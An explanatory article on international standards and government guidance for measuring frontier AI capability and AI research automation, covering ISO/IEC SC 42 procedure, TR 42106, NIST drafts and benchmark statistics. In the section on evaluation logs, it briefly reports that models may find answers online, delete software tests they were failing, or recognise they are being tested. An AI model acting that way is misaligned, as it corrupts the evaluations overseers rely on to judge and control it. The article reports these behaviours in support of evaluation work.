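# International technical standards for measuring AI capability and the automation of AI research

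## What a technical standard is, and why automated AI research has become a subject for one

A technical standard is a written agreement on a common way of doing something, such as how wide to build a shipping container, how two devices open a Wi-Fi connection, or how a laboratory should test a product. Committees of experts write standards under bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and companies mostly decide for themselves whether to follow them. Standards bodies have been working on artificial intelligence since the late 2010s. In 2026, companies and researchers proposed extending that work to measuring what the most capable AI systems can do and how much AI research those systems now carry out themselves.

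### Standards, technical regulations and conformity assessment

A standard is usually defined, in formal terms, as a consensus document, approved by a recognised body, that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. This definition comes from Guide 2, a vocabulary that ISO and IEC publish. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology adopted it in *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024).

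That wording doesn't specify whether compliance is mandatory, but trade law does. The World Trade Organization (WTO) *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a treaty governing how product rules may affect trade between members, uses "standard" only for documents with which compliance is voluntary and calls the mandatory kind "technical regulations". The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022) notes that the two are often confused. The mistake is easy to make because the same text can be either. If a parliament copies a voluntary standard into law word for word, companies that were free to ignore it must now comply.

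Someone also has to check whether a product or process meets the requirements of a standard or technical regulation. The WTO calls any procedure for doing this "conformity assessment", which includes sampling, laboratory testing, inspection and accreditation. Either the maker or an outside body can do the checking.

The kind of document most relevant to AI is the measurement standard, which sets out an agreed way to measure and report a property but does not specify which values are acceptable. Governments have agreed on standards of this kind for cars. (Metrologists often use the same term for a physical reference, such as a calibrated weight, and NIST's plan uses it that way.)

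### Method, threshold and consequence

To limit the carbon dioxide that new cars emit, a government has to decide how to measure the emissions, what limit to set, and what happens to a manufacturer that exceeds it. For cars sold in Europe, one document sets out the measurement method and another sets the limit and the consequences of exceeding it.

The method comes from the United Nations' *Global technical regulation No. 15* (2014), which fixes a worldwide test procedure for cars and vans, including the speeds the vehicle must follow on a roller bench (the driving cycle), the equipment and the calculations. To build the driving cycle, the drafters collected data on real driving from the participating countries and weighted them by each region's share of the world's mileage. They then cut the recordings into idling periods and short trips, and recombined these at random into many draft cycles.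 They chose the draft that best matched certain dynamic properties of the original data and adjusted it until ordinary cars could follow it. They also accepted wider tolerances than the best laboratories would have needed, so that laboratories without the newest equipment could run the test.

The drafters left emissions limits out of the document "for the time being" because they expected regions to go on differing in how strict they wanted to be. They noted that a later phase of the work might address limits. Despite the word "regulation" in its title, the document applies to car makers only once a government writes it into regional or national law.

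The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2019) sets the threshold, meaning the value that calls for some action once a manufacturer reaches it. The target for the average new car in the EU was 95 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre from 2020, and it fell to 15% below its 2021 level from 2025. Each manufacturer has its own target within this scheme. The law also has to specify the test procedure, because a gentler driving cycle would lower the reading without any change to the car. It specifies an older procedure until the end of 2020 and the new one after that.

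A manufacturer that exceeds its target pays €95 per excess gram for each new vehicle, according to *Reduction in CO2 emissions of new passenger cars*, a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. A company that registers 100,000 cars and exceeds its target by 3 grams would owe €28.5 million.

Lawmakers can change one of these parts without changing the others. In June 2025 the EU let manufacturers meet their targets on average over 2025 to 2027 instead of in each year. This concession required no change to the test.

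The parts can also arrive at different times, with the measurement method first and the threshold later. When the EU introduced a second test, which measures pollutants with portable instruments on the open road, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/427* (2016) provided for a first period in which the results served only for monitoring. Binding limits were to follow in two steps, with an allowance for measurement error. According to a later regulation on EUR-Lex, the Commission's research centre reviewed the instruments in 2020 and 2021, and the Commission then judged that it could reduce the allowance, making the limits stricter.

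Experts still disagree about what quantity to measure in AI, so car emissions tests are an attractive but imperfect model. Those tests measure grams of carbon dioxide, a physical quantity, and the disagreement is about which driving conditions to measure it under.

### Benchmarks, evaluations and what they are meant to capture

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. An evaluation is the whole process of testing particular systems under stated conditions and reporting the results. For example, NIST analysed how 22 leading language models performed on three benchmarks (GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite). The evaluation included choosing the models, running them and working out the uncertainty of each score. Two evaluators can therefore use the same benchmark and report different scores for the same model, for instance because one allowed it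 more attempts.

People use benchmark scores to learn about a capability, such as skill at mathematics. Social scientists call such a capability a construct, meaning a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly, unlike a person's height. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out how to test whether benchmark scores represent a construct at all. Scores on two mathematics benchmarks should rise and fall together across models (convergent validity). They should also correlate more closely with each other than either does with scores on a test of geography or history trivia (discriminant validity). If all the scores correlate equally, the mathematics benchmarks may be measuring only a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

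The simplest formal version is a latent factor model, which explains many observed scores by a smaller number of hidden constructs. The score on benchmark *j* is

score_j = λ_j1·f_1 + … + λ_jk·f_k + e_j

where *f_1* to *f_k* are the constructs, each λ is the weight with which a construct enters that score, and *e_j* is whatever the constructs leave unexplained. An analyst fits the weights to the scores of many models and looks at whether the mathematics benchmarks load on a factor of their own.

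A standards committee can agree on how to run a test and report the result, but it takes evidence to show that the result measures "mathematical ability". Even agreement on running and reporting tests is recent. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that closed in March 2026, described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". A best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, 2026), a group of government AI institutes and offices, does not cover how to interpret results. It also excludes agentic evaluations, which test a system on long tasks that involve using tools, the kind of work that makes up most research.

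### When AI does AI research

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research and development work that people did before. The term covers both assisting research and directing it. A system that assists might write the code for an experiment that a scientist has designed, or summarise the results. A system that directs research picks the question, decides which experiment to run next and judges when a line of work has failed. Plenty of real work will fall between the two.

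This distinction makes it hard to measure automation with a single number. Suppose that in one company AI writes nearly all the code while people choose every experiment, and that in another AI writes much less code but chooses most of the experiments. The first company is more automated if we count code, and the second is if we count decisions. Counting decisions seems more important for human control, but it is surely harder, because code is written down while a decision may only be mentioned in a meeting.

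The most extreme form is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. It is fully autonomous when no person directs the process. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI said in September 2026 that the fully autonomous form was not happening at that time.

Automated AI research entered the standards debate in 2026 because frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, were reporting that AI did a growing part of their research, and each used its own scale. Because no shared scale exists, nobody can compare one company's figures with another's, and a government could not tell whether automation had doubled across the industry in a year. States face a similar difficulty with one another, which OpenAI gave as a reason for proposing international standards that would cover, among other things, the measurement of progress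 towards recursive self-improvement.

### The 2019 case for standards as coordination

The idea that standards could coordinate the development of AI predates all of these figures. Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, a report for the Center for the Governance of AI in Oxford, argued that countries competing for AI investment might undercut one another's safety rules, and that existing standards bodies could address this without a new institution. Part of his reasoning was that agreeing on a definition or a measurement builds trust between rivals, which can support a stricter agreement later, as when a framework convention on the ozone layer preceded the Montreal Protocol and its enforced controls.

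Cihon divided standards into two kinds, network and enforced, according to the incentives of those who follow them. Companies adopt network standards without outside pressure because they benefit from doing so. A phone maker, for example, uses the common protocol so that its phones can connect with everyone else's. Enforced standards, such as those on pollution, impose costs on the companies that comply while the benefits go to outsiders, so they need pressure from regulators, customers or the public. Both kinds can apply to a product or to a process, meaning the way an organisation works.

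Cihon's main example of an enforced process standard was ISO 14001, on environmental management. By 2017 it had more than 360,000 certifications in 171 countries, although certification could cost over $100,000 per facility. Firms will therefore sometimes pay a lot to meet a standard that is formally voluntary. But Cihon acknowledged that ISO 14001 has not solved the larger environmental problems, and he expected AI standards to be an incomplete solution too.

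He sketched two standards for AI. The first was a safety process that might begin as a checklist for researchers to complete before starting a project. It could grow into certification by outside bodies, with monitoring of high-risk work, perhaps by tracking the use of large amounts of computing hardware. The second was a standard for assessing the capabilities of AI systems consistently across the world. Governments could use it to judge how dangerous a system was, or as the basis for an international agreement, much as ISO's standards for measuring greenhouse gas emissions support the Paris climate agreement. He added that such a standard "cannot come ahead of fundamental research".

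NIST took the same view five years later. Its 2024 plan warns that a standard written before the science is mature may be counterproductive or even technically incoherent. The agency judged methods and metrics for testing AI ready for standardisation. It listed test datasets among the topics that needed more scientific work first, and joint decision-making by people and AI systems among those that needed significant groundwork. Human oversight of automated research would require something close to this joint decision-making.

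Cihon found many precedents for standards on products and development processes, but none for standards that govern fundamental research. This is his least encouraging finding, and it applies directly to automated research. He argued that the further an activity is from ordinary market transactions, the less reason anyone has to adopt a standard for it without outside pressure. The WTO agreement is little help here because it covers only products and the processes related to them.

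Cihon's capability standard would have described a system that a company sells and outsiders can test. A standard for the share of research done by AI would have to describe a process inside the laboratory that customers never see. Compliance could slow the developer down or expose its secrets while much of the benefit went to others. Under Cihon's scheme, that is the hardest kind of standard to establish, and the 2026 proposals would also make it voluntary. Can voluntary standards cover automated AI research, including the points at which human oversight has to tighten?

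## How ISO and IEC write AI measurement standards

ISO and IEC write most of their AI standards in a joint subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). SC 42 is an obvious place to write an international standard for measuring automated AI research, but its measurement documents so far deal with quite different questions.

### Who sits on SC 42

The members of SC 42 are national bodies, the organisations that represent countries in ISO or IEC. ANSI, a private non-profit, represents the United States and runs SC 42's secretariat. China's national body belongs to the government's market regulator. A government may therefore control a national body, but neither governments nor companies have seats of their own.

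Each country has one vote under the Directives, the rulebook that ISO/IEC (2026) reissued this year. If different bodies represent a country in ISO and IEC, they must form a single delegation. National bodies that commit to active work are P-members (for "participating") and vote on drafts. O-members observe and may comment.

Experts nominated by the national bodies draft the standards in working groups. Many of these experts work for companies, so an engineer at a frontier developer could help write a standard if a national body nominated them.

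International organisations can also join as non-voting liaisons. An organisation in "category A" may comment on drafts, send experts and propose new projects, but it must be non-profit and have members across the world or a broad region. Those in "category C" can only join a working group. No single company qualifies for either category, though an industry association might. A frontier developer that wanted SC 42 to standardise the measurement of research automation would need to persuade a national body, or another organisation that can propose projects, to propose one on that topic.

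### From proposal to publication

An International Standard goes through up to seven stages.

| Stage | Document | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | Preliminary work item | The committee studies a subject that may not be mature enough for a standard |
| Proposal | New work item proposal | P-members vote on whether to start |
| Preparatory | Working draft | Experts write the text |
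| Committee | Committee draft | National bodies comment and look for consensus |
| Enquiry | Draft International Standard | National bodies vote, including those outside the committee |
| Approval | Final draft International Standard | National bodies vote on the finished text |
| Publication | International Standard | ISO and IEC publish |

The first vote lasts 12 weeks, or eight if the committee's chair shortens it. A proposal needs a two-thirds majority of the P-members voting. Abstentions don't count, and neither do votes against that give no reason. Suppose 15 countries vote yes, nine vote no and six abstain, and two of the nine give no reason. The proposal passes with 15 of 22 counted votes, or 68%. If those two had given reasons, it would have had 15 of 24, or 62.5%, and failed.

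To go ahead, a proposal must win the vote, and at least five of the P-members voting yes must nominate experts to work on the project (four if the committee has fewer than 17 P-members). The committee can ask for an exception if it can document that very few members have the necessary knowledge. This could matter for frontier AI, because only a few countries have frontier developers.

Committees then draft by consensus, which doesn't require unanimity. Under the Directives, they should resolve substantial objections and leave enough time to do so before the approval stage. Under the voting rules that applied until October 2026, a draft passed the enquiry and approval votes if two thirds of the P-members voting were in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast were against.

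An International Standard is usually said to take about three years to develop, and new rules make that a limit. ISO (2026) announced that from 5 October 2026 one rulebook would replace the separate ISO, IEC and JTC 1 supplements, and that every project would have to reach approval within 36 months. ISO and IEC will cancel a project that misses the deadline, though an International Standard can get one extension of up to 12 months. They will also cancel a project that hasn't reached the enquiry stage six months before its deadline.

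If several laboratories need to test whether a method gives them the same result, the committee can pause the project, and the testing time doesn't count toward the project's time limit. A committee writing a test for AI agents could use this pause to check that the test works in more than one laboratory before voting on the final text.

A subject as new as research automation might start as a preliminary work item, a category for emerging technologies that are not yet mature enough for a standard. The committee would then have 24 months to turn it into a proposal. With the 36 months and the extension added, the project could take up to six years to reach the approval stage, not counting the ballot on the proposal or any pause for laboratory tests. A well-prepared project could be much faster.

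### Standards, specifications and reports

SC 42 publishes three main kinds of document, and a reader can't tell from the ISO/IEC number on the cover how much agreement there was on the text.

An International Standard needs the most agreement because it must pass both the enquiry vote and the approval vote. It can contain requirements, which an auditor can check and a law can refer to.

A Technical Specification can contain requirements too, but it skips the wider enquiry and traditionally needs a two-thirds majority of the committee's own P-members. Committees use it when a subject is still developing or when they can't yet agree on a full standard. ISO's or IEC's technical management board, which oversees the committees, can also tell a committee to submit its latest draft for publication as a specification. A Technical Specification seems a better fit than an International Standard for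 a measurement method that may need changing in two years.

A Technical Report contains information, such as a survey of existing methods, and no requirements, so there is nothing in it to comply with. It has traditionally needed only a simple majority of the P-members voting for approval, and the Directives don't require a new work item ballot to start one.

### A worked case: benchmarking in TR 42106

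SC 42's most direct treatment of AI benchmarks is a Technical Report, ISO/IEC TR 42106, *Overview of differentiated benchmarking of AI system quality characteristics*. The 21-page report came out on 20 July 2026 and costs 135 Swiss francs. The German standards institute's catalogue assigns it to ISO/IEC's working group on trustworthiness.

"Differentiated" benchmarking means that the amount and kind of testing depend on how much harm a system could do. The introduction to ISO/IEC's published edition compares two systems that estimate people's disposable income. One is a simple statistical model that a company uses to choose advertisements, and the other is a large neural network that a bank uses to decide on housing loans. Holding both to the same reference values would be odd.

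The committee draft dates from 2024 and the final draft from December 2025. National bodies voted on the final draft from 22 December to 16 February 2026, and publication followed five months later. Even a document without requirements therefore took more than a year and a half to go from committee draft to publication.

#### What an evaluator gets from it

TR 42106 defines a benchmark as a "reference point against which comparisons can be made", and the thing compared is a quality characteristic of an AI system, such as its reliability. The word more usually means a set of tasks with a scoring rule, so a developer and a standards expert could agree to "use a benchmark" when the developer means a test and the expert means a target value. The drafters arrived at their definition after searching the terminology databases of ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN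 agency for telecommunications, where they found 76 results and reduced them to 14 definitions.

A table in ISO/IEC's final draft lists 12 common tasks and the measures that suit them. The tasks include classifying items, detecting objects in images, forecasting a time series and summarising text, but none involves using tools, writing software or carrying out a long project. The drafters noted that existing metrics mainly cover whether a system does its task correctly, and that there appear to be no measures for reliability, maintainability, usability and security.

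The document is more useful on how a sound measure can mislead. Object detection systems are usually scored on mean average precision, which averages performance over types of object. Suppose a driverless car's system scores 0.95 on each of nine types of road sign and 0.50 on pedestrians. Its mean is 0.905, which looks good even though the system does badly on pedestrians, where failure matters most. The final draft uses this example of pedestrians and street signs, but without the numbers.

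The drafters give a medical example using the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged patients who are ill) with recall (the share of ill patients the system flags). Using the score assumes that a hospital can act on every flag. If doctors have time for only 20 patients a day, they need to know whether the top 20 on the list are the right ones, which the F1 score doesn't measure. Buyers also can't compare systems whose developers report different measures.

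#### What it leaves open

TR 42106's main proposal is "levels of specification". Each level of potential harm would have its own table, with quality characteristics as columns, testing actions as rows, and the standard to follow in each cell. An evaluator would find the table for the right level and look up the tests.

ISO/IEC's committee draft (2024) included a sample table for low-risk systems that crossed eight characteristics with eight actions. Only five of its 64 cells contained a standard, and the row for overseeing decisions was empty. Some gaps may have been deliberate, since low-risk systems need less testing, but the draft had no completed table for high-risk systems for comparison. The draft also conceded that dividing a continuous range of harm into levels could require arbitrary boundaries.

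The 2024 draft then applied existing frameworks to three cases. The first was a system that recommended training courses to about 120,000 employees from a catalogue of about 5,000. Its developers measured how often it predicted the courses people took, and they worried about bias in the training data. The draft found that ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how an organisation should manage AI, advises assessing and documenting the system's effects on people but gives no benchmark for bias, such as a comparison of the system's precision across groups of employees.

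The other cases were a customer service chatbot and a system that planned patients' care in hospital. For the hospital system, the drafters used a five-class risk scheme by the German Data Ethics Commission and concluded that the system would fall in class 4 or class 5. Class 4 permits a system subject to audits and monitoring, while class 5 forbids it, so the scheme did not settle whether the hospital could use the system. In all three cases the drafters judged the existing approaches "necessary, but not sufficient". The published edition keeps the same three cases.

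#### How the text changed

Much of the wording became softer between the two drafts. Treating AI systems from a sociotechnical perspective, meaning together with the people and organisations around them, was "necessary" in the 2024 draft but "helpful" in the December 2025 draft. The wording on validating systems from this perspective changed from "must be validated" to "are best validated". The reason is probably partly editorial, since a Technical Report can't contain requirements.

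Other changes removed substantive content. The final draft dropped the 2024 draft's warning that management standards can't produce trustworthy products by themselves and need technical standards alongside them. The marked-up copy of the final draft also shows a deleted passage explaining that ISO's management standards contain no target values, so an organisation could use benchmarks as thresholds for its controls. That passage was the clearest attempt in any of these versions to connect a method to a threshold.

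In 2024, the editors had also left a note asking a contributor to explain why complex, adaptive systems are hard to benchmark, with some ideas from control theory. The final draft has neither the note nor the explanation, and the section still ends by observing that new methods could be proposed. The final draft adds two references on large language models, including one to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, a broad testing project from Stanford. Both references support a remark that evaluations of such models are not uniform.

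For automated AI research, TR 42106 offers some vocabulary, a good warning about averages, and the idea of matching tests to potential harm, but no procedure for testing a frontier model.

### The other measurement documents

ISO/IEC TS 4213, a Technical Specification from 2022, is the narrowest of SC 42's other measurement documents. It covers how to measure how well a system sorts items into categories. SC 42 is replacing it with a version that will also cover regression (predicting a number), clustering (grouping similar items) and recommendation. In January 2026, the AI Standards Hub's page *ISO/IEC CD TR 42106*, part of a British catalogue of standards, described the new version as an approved project. The same catalogue listed a project numbered 23282, on evaluating the accuracy of systems that process human language.

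Two documents deal with quality more broadly. ISO/IEC 25059, first published in 2023, is a quality model, a shared list of characteristics that a buyer or tester can ask about. TR 42106 takes eight characteristics from this list, including functional suitability, security and portability. ISO/IEC circulated a revised version of the model for enquiry in 2025. The revision was still a draft in May 2026, and the catalogue entry for the European edition listed a publication date of July 2027. The companion document, TS 25058, explains how to evaluate a system using the quality model. ISO/IEC (2024) published it in January 2024 and had marked it for revision by February 2026.

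The 42119 series, on testing AI systems, comes closer to what frontier evaluators do. In 2025, SC 42 planned for the series to include parts on red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and on the quality of systems that generate text from prompts. Both parts would apply to a modern chatbot, but red teaming looks for failures, and text quality is only one aspect of what a model can do.

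None of these documents or projects measures general capability, the performance of agents on long tasks, or the share of AI research that AI carries out. This is partly because a quality model is used to assess whether a product suits its intended use, whereas a general capability measure covers what a system could do across many uses, including unintended ones. Research automation is a process inside a laboratory rather than a property of a product, so SC 42 would probably need a new project to cover it, not just a revision of 25059.

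The standards bodies' joint plans don't call for a project on frontier capability either. In December 2025 ISO, IEC and the ITU issued the Seoul Statement at a summit with more than 300 participants from 65 countries. According to ANSI's *International Standards Organizations Issue Seoul Statement on AI Standards* (2025), they committed to including socio-technical questions in standards, understanding how standards affect human rights, building a more inclusive community and helping countries develop AI skills. These aims are broad, and a project on frontier capability could fit under the first.

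### NIST's zero drafts

Much of the early work on a standard goes into producing a draft good enough to debate. In 2025, NIST began a pilot project to shorten this phase by writing "zero drafts". The agency collects ideas from the public, writes as complete a draft as it can, and offers it to a standards body as a starting point. The project's first topics were how to document datasets and models, and how to test and evaluate AI systems.

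NIST can also draw on its AI Consortium, which it set up in 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium. The consortium brings companies, universities and civil society groups into NIST's work on measuring AI, so people who would not join a standards committee can contribute to a text before the committee sees it.

A zero draft would fit easily into SC 42's procedure because, under the Directives, anyone proposing a new project should supply a first working draft if possible. NIST couldn't submit it on its own, since only national bodies and a few others can propose projects. ANSI would have to submit it, or NIST could take it to a different standards body.

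Almost all the time saved comes before the working draft. The ballot on the proposal still takes eight to 12 weeks, and the enquiry and approval votes still follow. Other countries can also rewrite the text, and may be more eager to do so if it looks like American policy. The new Directives replace JTC 1's old fast track with a separate process for adopting existing documents, but a draft that no organisation has yet approved seems a poor candidate for it.

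### Slow, short of expertise and competitive?

Critics say that formal standards take too long for AI, and TR 42106 supports this criticism. Its final draft still gave ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, as examples of established test datasets, citing papers from 2009 and 1998. An evaluator would learn very little about a 2026 model from either dataset.

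Some parts of a measurement standard go out of date faster than others. Rules on how to report uncertainty, or on how many attempts a model gets, could last for years even as the tasks change. SC 42 could standardise these rules and leave the tasks to a list that someone updates more often. The complaint that standards go out of date is right about any standard that names particular benchmarks, but much weaker for one that sets out how to run and report them. The new 36-month limit helps a little, but cancelling a late project doesn't produce a standard any sooner.

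The report on benchmarking AI relies largely on textbooks and has two references on evaluating language models, so its drafters probably included few people who evaluate frontier models. This evidence is indirect, because the drafters were writing about AI systems of every kind, and most of those are not frontier models. Still, the unanswered editor's note shows how much a section can depend on one person finding the time.

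The rules allow frontier experts to take part. ISO and IEC can even set up a temporary evaluation group with an open call for people from outside the usual standards community, although such a group can only recommend work, not write standards. It is harder to give employers a reason to send their experts, because they have to pay for travel and give up staff time, and a company with few evaluators would rather have them testing its next model. Zero drafts reduce this burden, because commenting on a text takes much less time than sitting on a committee for three years.

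States compete for leadership, and China says so openly. According to *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), an official of the country's market regulator said on 24 November that China was leading 29 foundational AI standards projects in ISO and IEC and coordinating 49 on applications in particular industries. The newspaper described this as a change from active participation to leadership. The regulator had organised leading companies and research institutes to run the foundational projects, in fields such as data governance, human–computer interaction and safety. According to a Chinese standards institute, one of China's completed standards, on data quality, is already used as a reference in Europe.

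The figure of 29 may overstate the country's influence. It comes from a government with an interest in a high number, and the official didn't separate finished standards from projects still under way, or say how many belong to SC 42. Leading a project also gives a country limited control, because the project leader has to set aside national positions and other countries can vote the result down.

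But proposing a project does bring an advantage, because the proposer nominates the project's leader and usually supplies the first draft, and most later discussion is about changing that draft. The United States has another advantage because ANSI runs SC 42's secretariat, which manages the committee's projects and monitors their deadlines.

This rivalry could help start work on a standard for research automation, because a country that wants to lead has a reason to contribute. The United States and China have one vote each, so neither could block the standard alone. But if either refused to use the published standard, it would not cover a large share of the laboratories whose research it was meant to measure.

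## What government institutes' guidance tells evaluators to do

Several government institutes regularly test frontier models and have begun to publish their methods, whereas SC 42 has not written a procedure for such tests. Ten governments compare testing methods in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), and OpenAI wants the international standards it proposed in 2026 to build on that work. The Network's guidance is voluntary but much more specific about language models than SC 42's report on benchmarking.

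### Ten members, and who is missing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI evaluation centre within NIST, founded the Network in November 2024, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The Network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

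The group was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. It took its present name after a meeting in San Diego, to reflect a new focus on the science of measurement, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The UK became its coordinator at the same time. The new focus may help the Network produce joint documents, because ten governments can probably agree more easily on how to measure a model than on how much risk to accept from it.

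China is the most important non-member because it has frontier developers of its own. It could still adopt the Network's methods, but it would have had no part in writing them. Chinese membership looks unlikely for now, since CAISI says its work in the Network should "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". India is not a member either, although the Network planned to meet at India's AI summit in February 2026. Kenya is the only African member, and there are no members from Latin America.

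### The best practice document, step by step

In July 2026, members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed *Best Practice*, a document for third-party evaluators (organisations that test models for businesses or governments). It covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers, and it assumes that evaluators use existing tests. The Network chose this subject because new evaluators will probably start with such tests.

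The members left out agentic evaluations, the interpretation of results, red teaming, and the building of new tests. They also left out propensity evaluations, which estimate how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps a person compared with a tool such as an internet search.

Before running anything, an evaluator writes down the purpose of the evaluation. The evaluator then defines the construct precisely, says what it excludes, and measures any component skills separately. For example, someone testing "graduate-level science" would have to say which sciences count.

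The evaluator then surveys the public benchmarks, records what each is meant to measure, and reads some of the questions. If all the best models score near the maximum on a benchmark, it can't distinguish between them. If its questions have leaked into training data, a model may score higher than it would on new questions. The Network also warns that automated grading can lead evaluators to choose constructs that are easy for a machine to score. Evaluators measuring research automation would face the same pressure to score code rather than research decisions.

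The next step is to set the protocol, the full set of procedures for the test. The Network advises evaluators always to grade every model's answers the same way, but it allows the prompts to differ. If the aim is to learn what each model can do, a prompt that suits one model and confuses another gives a misleading comparison.

Capability elicitation means finding a prompt and settings that bring out a model's ability. The Network recommends splitting the questions into three separate sets for this. With 200 questions, an evaluator might use four to explore the model's behaviour, 148 to tune the prompts and settings, and the last 48 only for the final score. An evaluator who also tunes on the last 48 is fitting the set-up to the questions used to score it. The Network counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

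The evaluator also has to choose how many attempts the model gets and how to combine the results. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. It has an 83% chance of at least one success in five attempts (the pass@5 rule), but only a 16% chance of succeeding in most of the five. The Network asks evaluators to choose a rule that fits their construct and to document it.

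When the code is ready, evaluators begin with small runs to catch errors and then launch the full test. The Network wants them to keep complete logs and record the model version, the company that served it, the settings, and whether the model's safeguards were on. Averages alone can hide serious problems, such as a model finding the answers online or deleting the software tests it was failing. Reading the transcripts is one of the main ways to notice these problems. Evaluators should also look for signs that the model recognised it was being tested, though it may do so without mentioning it.

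The document's advice on reporting appears throughout the other steps, not in a separate chapter. It includes stating the objective, the reasoning settings and the uncertainty of the results.

### What the members could not agree on

In February 2026, five months before the document appeared, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which set out eight areas of agreement and five open questions. Members agreed, for instance, that reports should describe each evaluation separately and that non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings. They did not agree on how flexible a report template should be, or on whether every evaluation needs a "risk model", a theory of how the measured characteristic could lead to harm.

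The hardest question was how to test AI systems as opposed to models. A system includes the model and what surrounds it, such as tools, instructions, safeguards and the scaffold, which is the software that lets the model work through a long task. Members agreed that evaluators should test systems but had not settled on how. This matters a great deal for research automation because a company's research agent may do much better with a large computing budget and access to the company's internal code than the same model would in an outside test.

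By July, some members had published their own answers, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarised after a Network meeting in Seoul. Singapore's institute proposed testing systems in realistic environments and using measures that reflect both the outcome and how the system reached it. The French institute advised evaluators with few resources to start from the decision a test should inform, and to run light tests before expensive ones. These are individual institutes' positions, and the Network has not yet turned them into a common text. Its next guidance will give particular attention to agents.

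Canada's institute recommended that evaluators share information openly by default in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which is on the website of ISED, the country's industry department. It made three exceptions: dangerous content, successful methods of attacking a model, and enough of the test questions to keep them out of training data. Evaluators could still give sensitive details to trusted bodies such as government institutes. A similar arrangement might help with research automation, because a developer could show an institute internal records that it would never publish.

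### NIST AI 800-2, still a draft

The Network's document builds on NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, and repeatedly refers evaluators to it for more detail. CAISI released NIST AI 800-2 as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and does not appear to have issued a final version. The Network was still citing the draft in July.

NIST wrote its draft for a wider audience than the Network's, including technical staff at companies that develop or deploy AI. The first two parts, on choosing benchmarks and running the evaluation, deal with much the same steps as the Network's text. The third covers analysing and reporting results, so evaluators need both documents to get from the objective to a finished report. NIST's draft also covers AI agents, but only where an automated benchmark can test them.

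One of the public comments, from Princeton University, argued that evaluators should measure reliability as well as accuracy. Two agents could both average 80% accuracy on 100 tasks, even if one always succeeds at the same 80 tasks and the other has an 80% chance of succeeding at each task. A user could learn which tasks to give the first agent, but would have to check everything the second one did.

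In August 2026, NIST also announced TEVV-Athlon, a draft framework for assessing the real-world effects of whole AI systems, including agents. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST intends the framework to be adaptable to many uses, so it will probably leave evaluators more choices than a fixed test procedure would.

### Accuracy on the benchmark and beyond it

A test's score can be ambiguous even when the test is run carefully. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the February 2026 publication NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalised accuracy, its performance across the broader universe of similar questions.

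Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly in a single run. Its score on that set is 80%. If the 100 questions are a simple random sample from a much larger population, the standard error for the population is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval for generalised accuracy extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so it runs from about 72% to 88%. NIST notes that this interval would be too wide for benchmark accuracy, because the benchmark's questions are fixed and the only uncertainty comes from differences in the model's answers to the same question across runs.

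That inconsistency matters more for some models than for others. Suppose this model always answers 60 of the questions correctly and gets each of the other 40 right half the time. Its expected score is 80%. If it scores exactly that, the intervals would be roughly as follows.

| What the evaluator wants to know | One run per question | Ten runs per question |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 74% to 86% | 78% to 82% |
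| Generalised accuracy | 72% to 88% | 75% to 85% |

Repeating the questions nearly removes the uncertainty about the model's score on the benchmark itself. It helps less in estimating how the model would score on the wider population of questions, because 100 questions are a small sample however often the model answers them. Even unlimited runs would leave a margin of error of almost five points either side, and only adding more questions would reduce it.

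This conflicts with the Network's advice on elicitation. A score of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way if the evaluator keeps 48 of 200 questions for the final score, and less than six if all 200 count. The Network acknowledges that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of questions in each set matters more.

NIST also recommends considering a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM), which estimates the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each question together. A simple version is

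log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

where *p* is the probability of a correct answer, *a* is the AI model's ability and *d* is the question's difficulty. The analyst treats the difficulties as random draws from a distribution, often a bell curve, and estimates how widely they vary. Averaging, by contrast, uses only the proportion of correct answers.

In NIST's tests on 22 language models, this method gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy with narrower intervals. It also showed that the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, were particularly hard for the models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were a poor guide to which questions were hard for the models.

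The method can also separate a model's inconsistency on one question from differences between questions. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, one about simple tables and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their success varied more from one table question to another. Averages don't show this difference, which is similar to the one Princeton's comment discussed.

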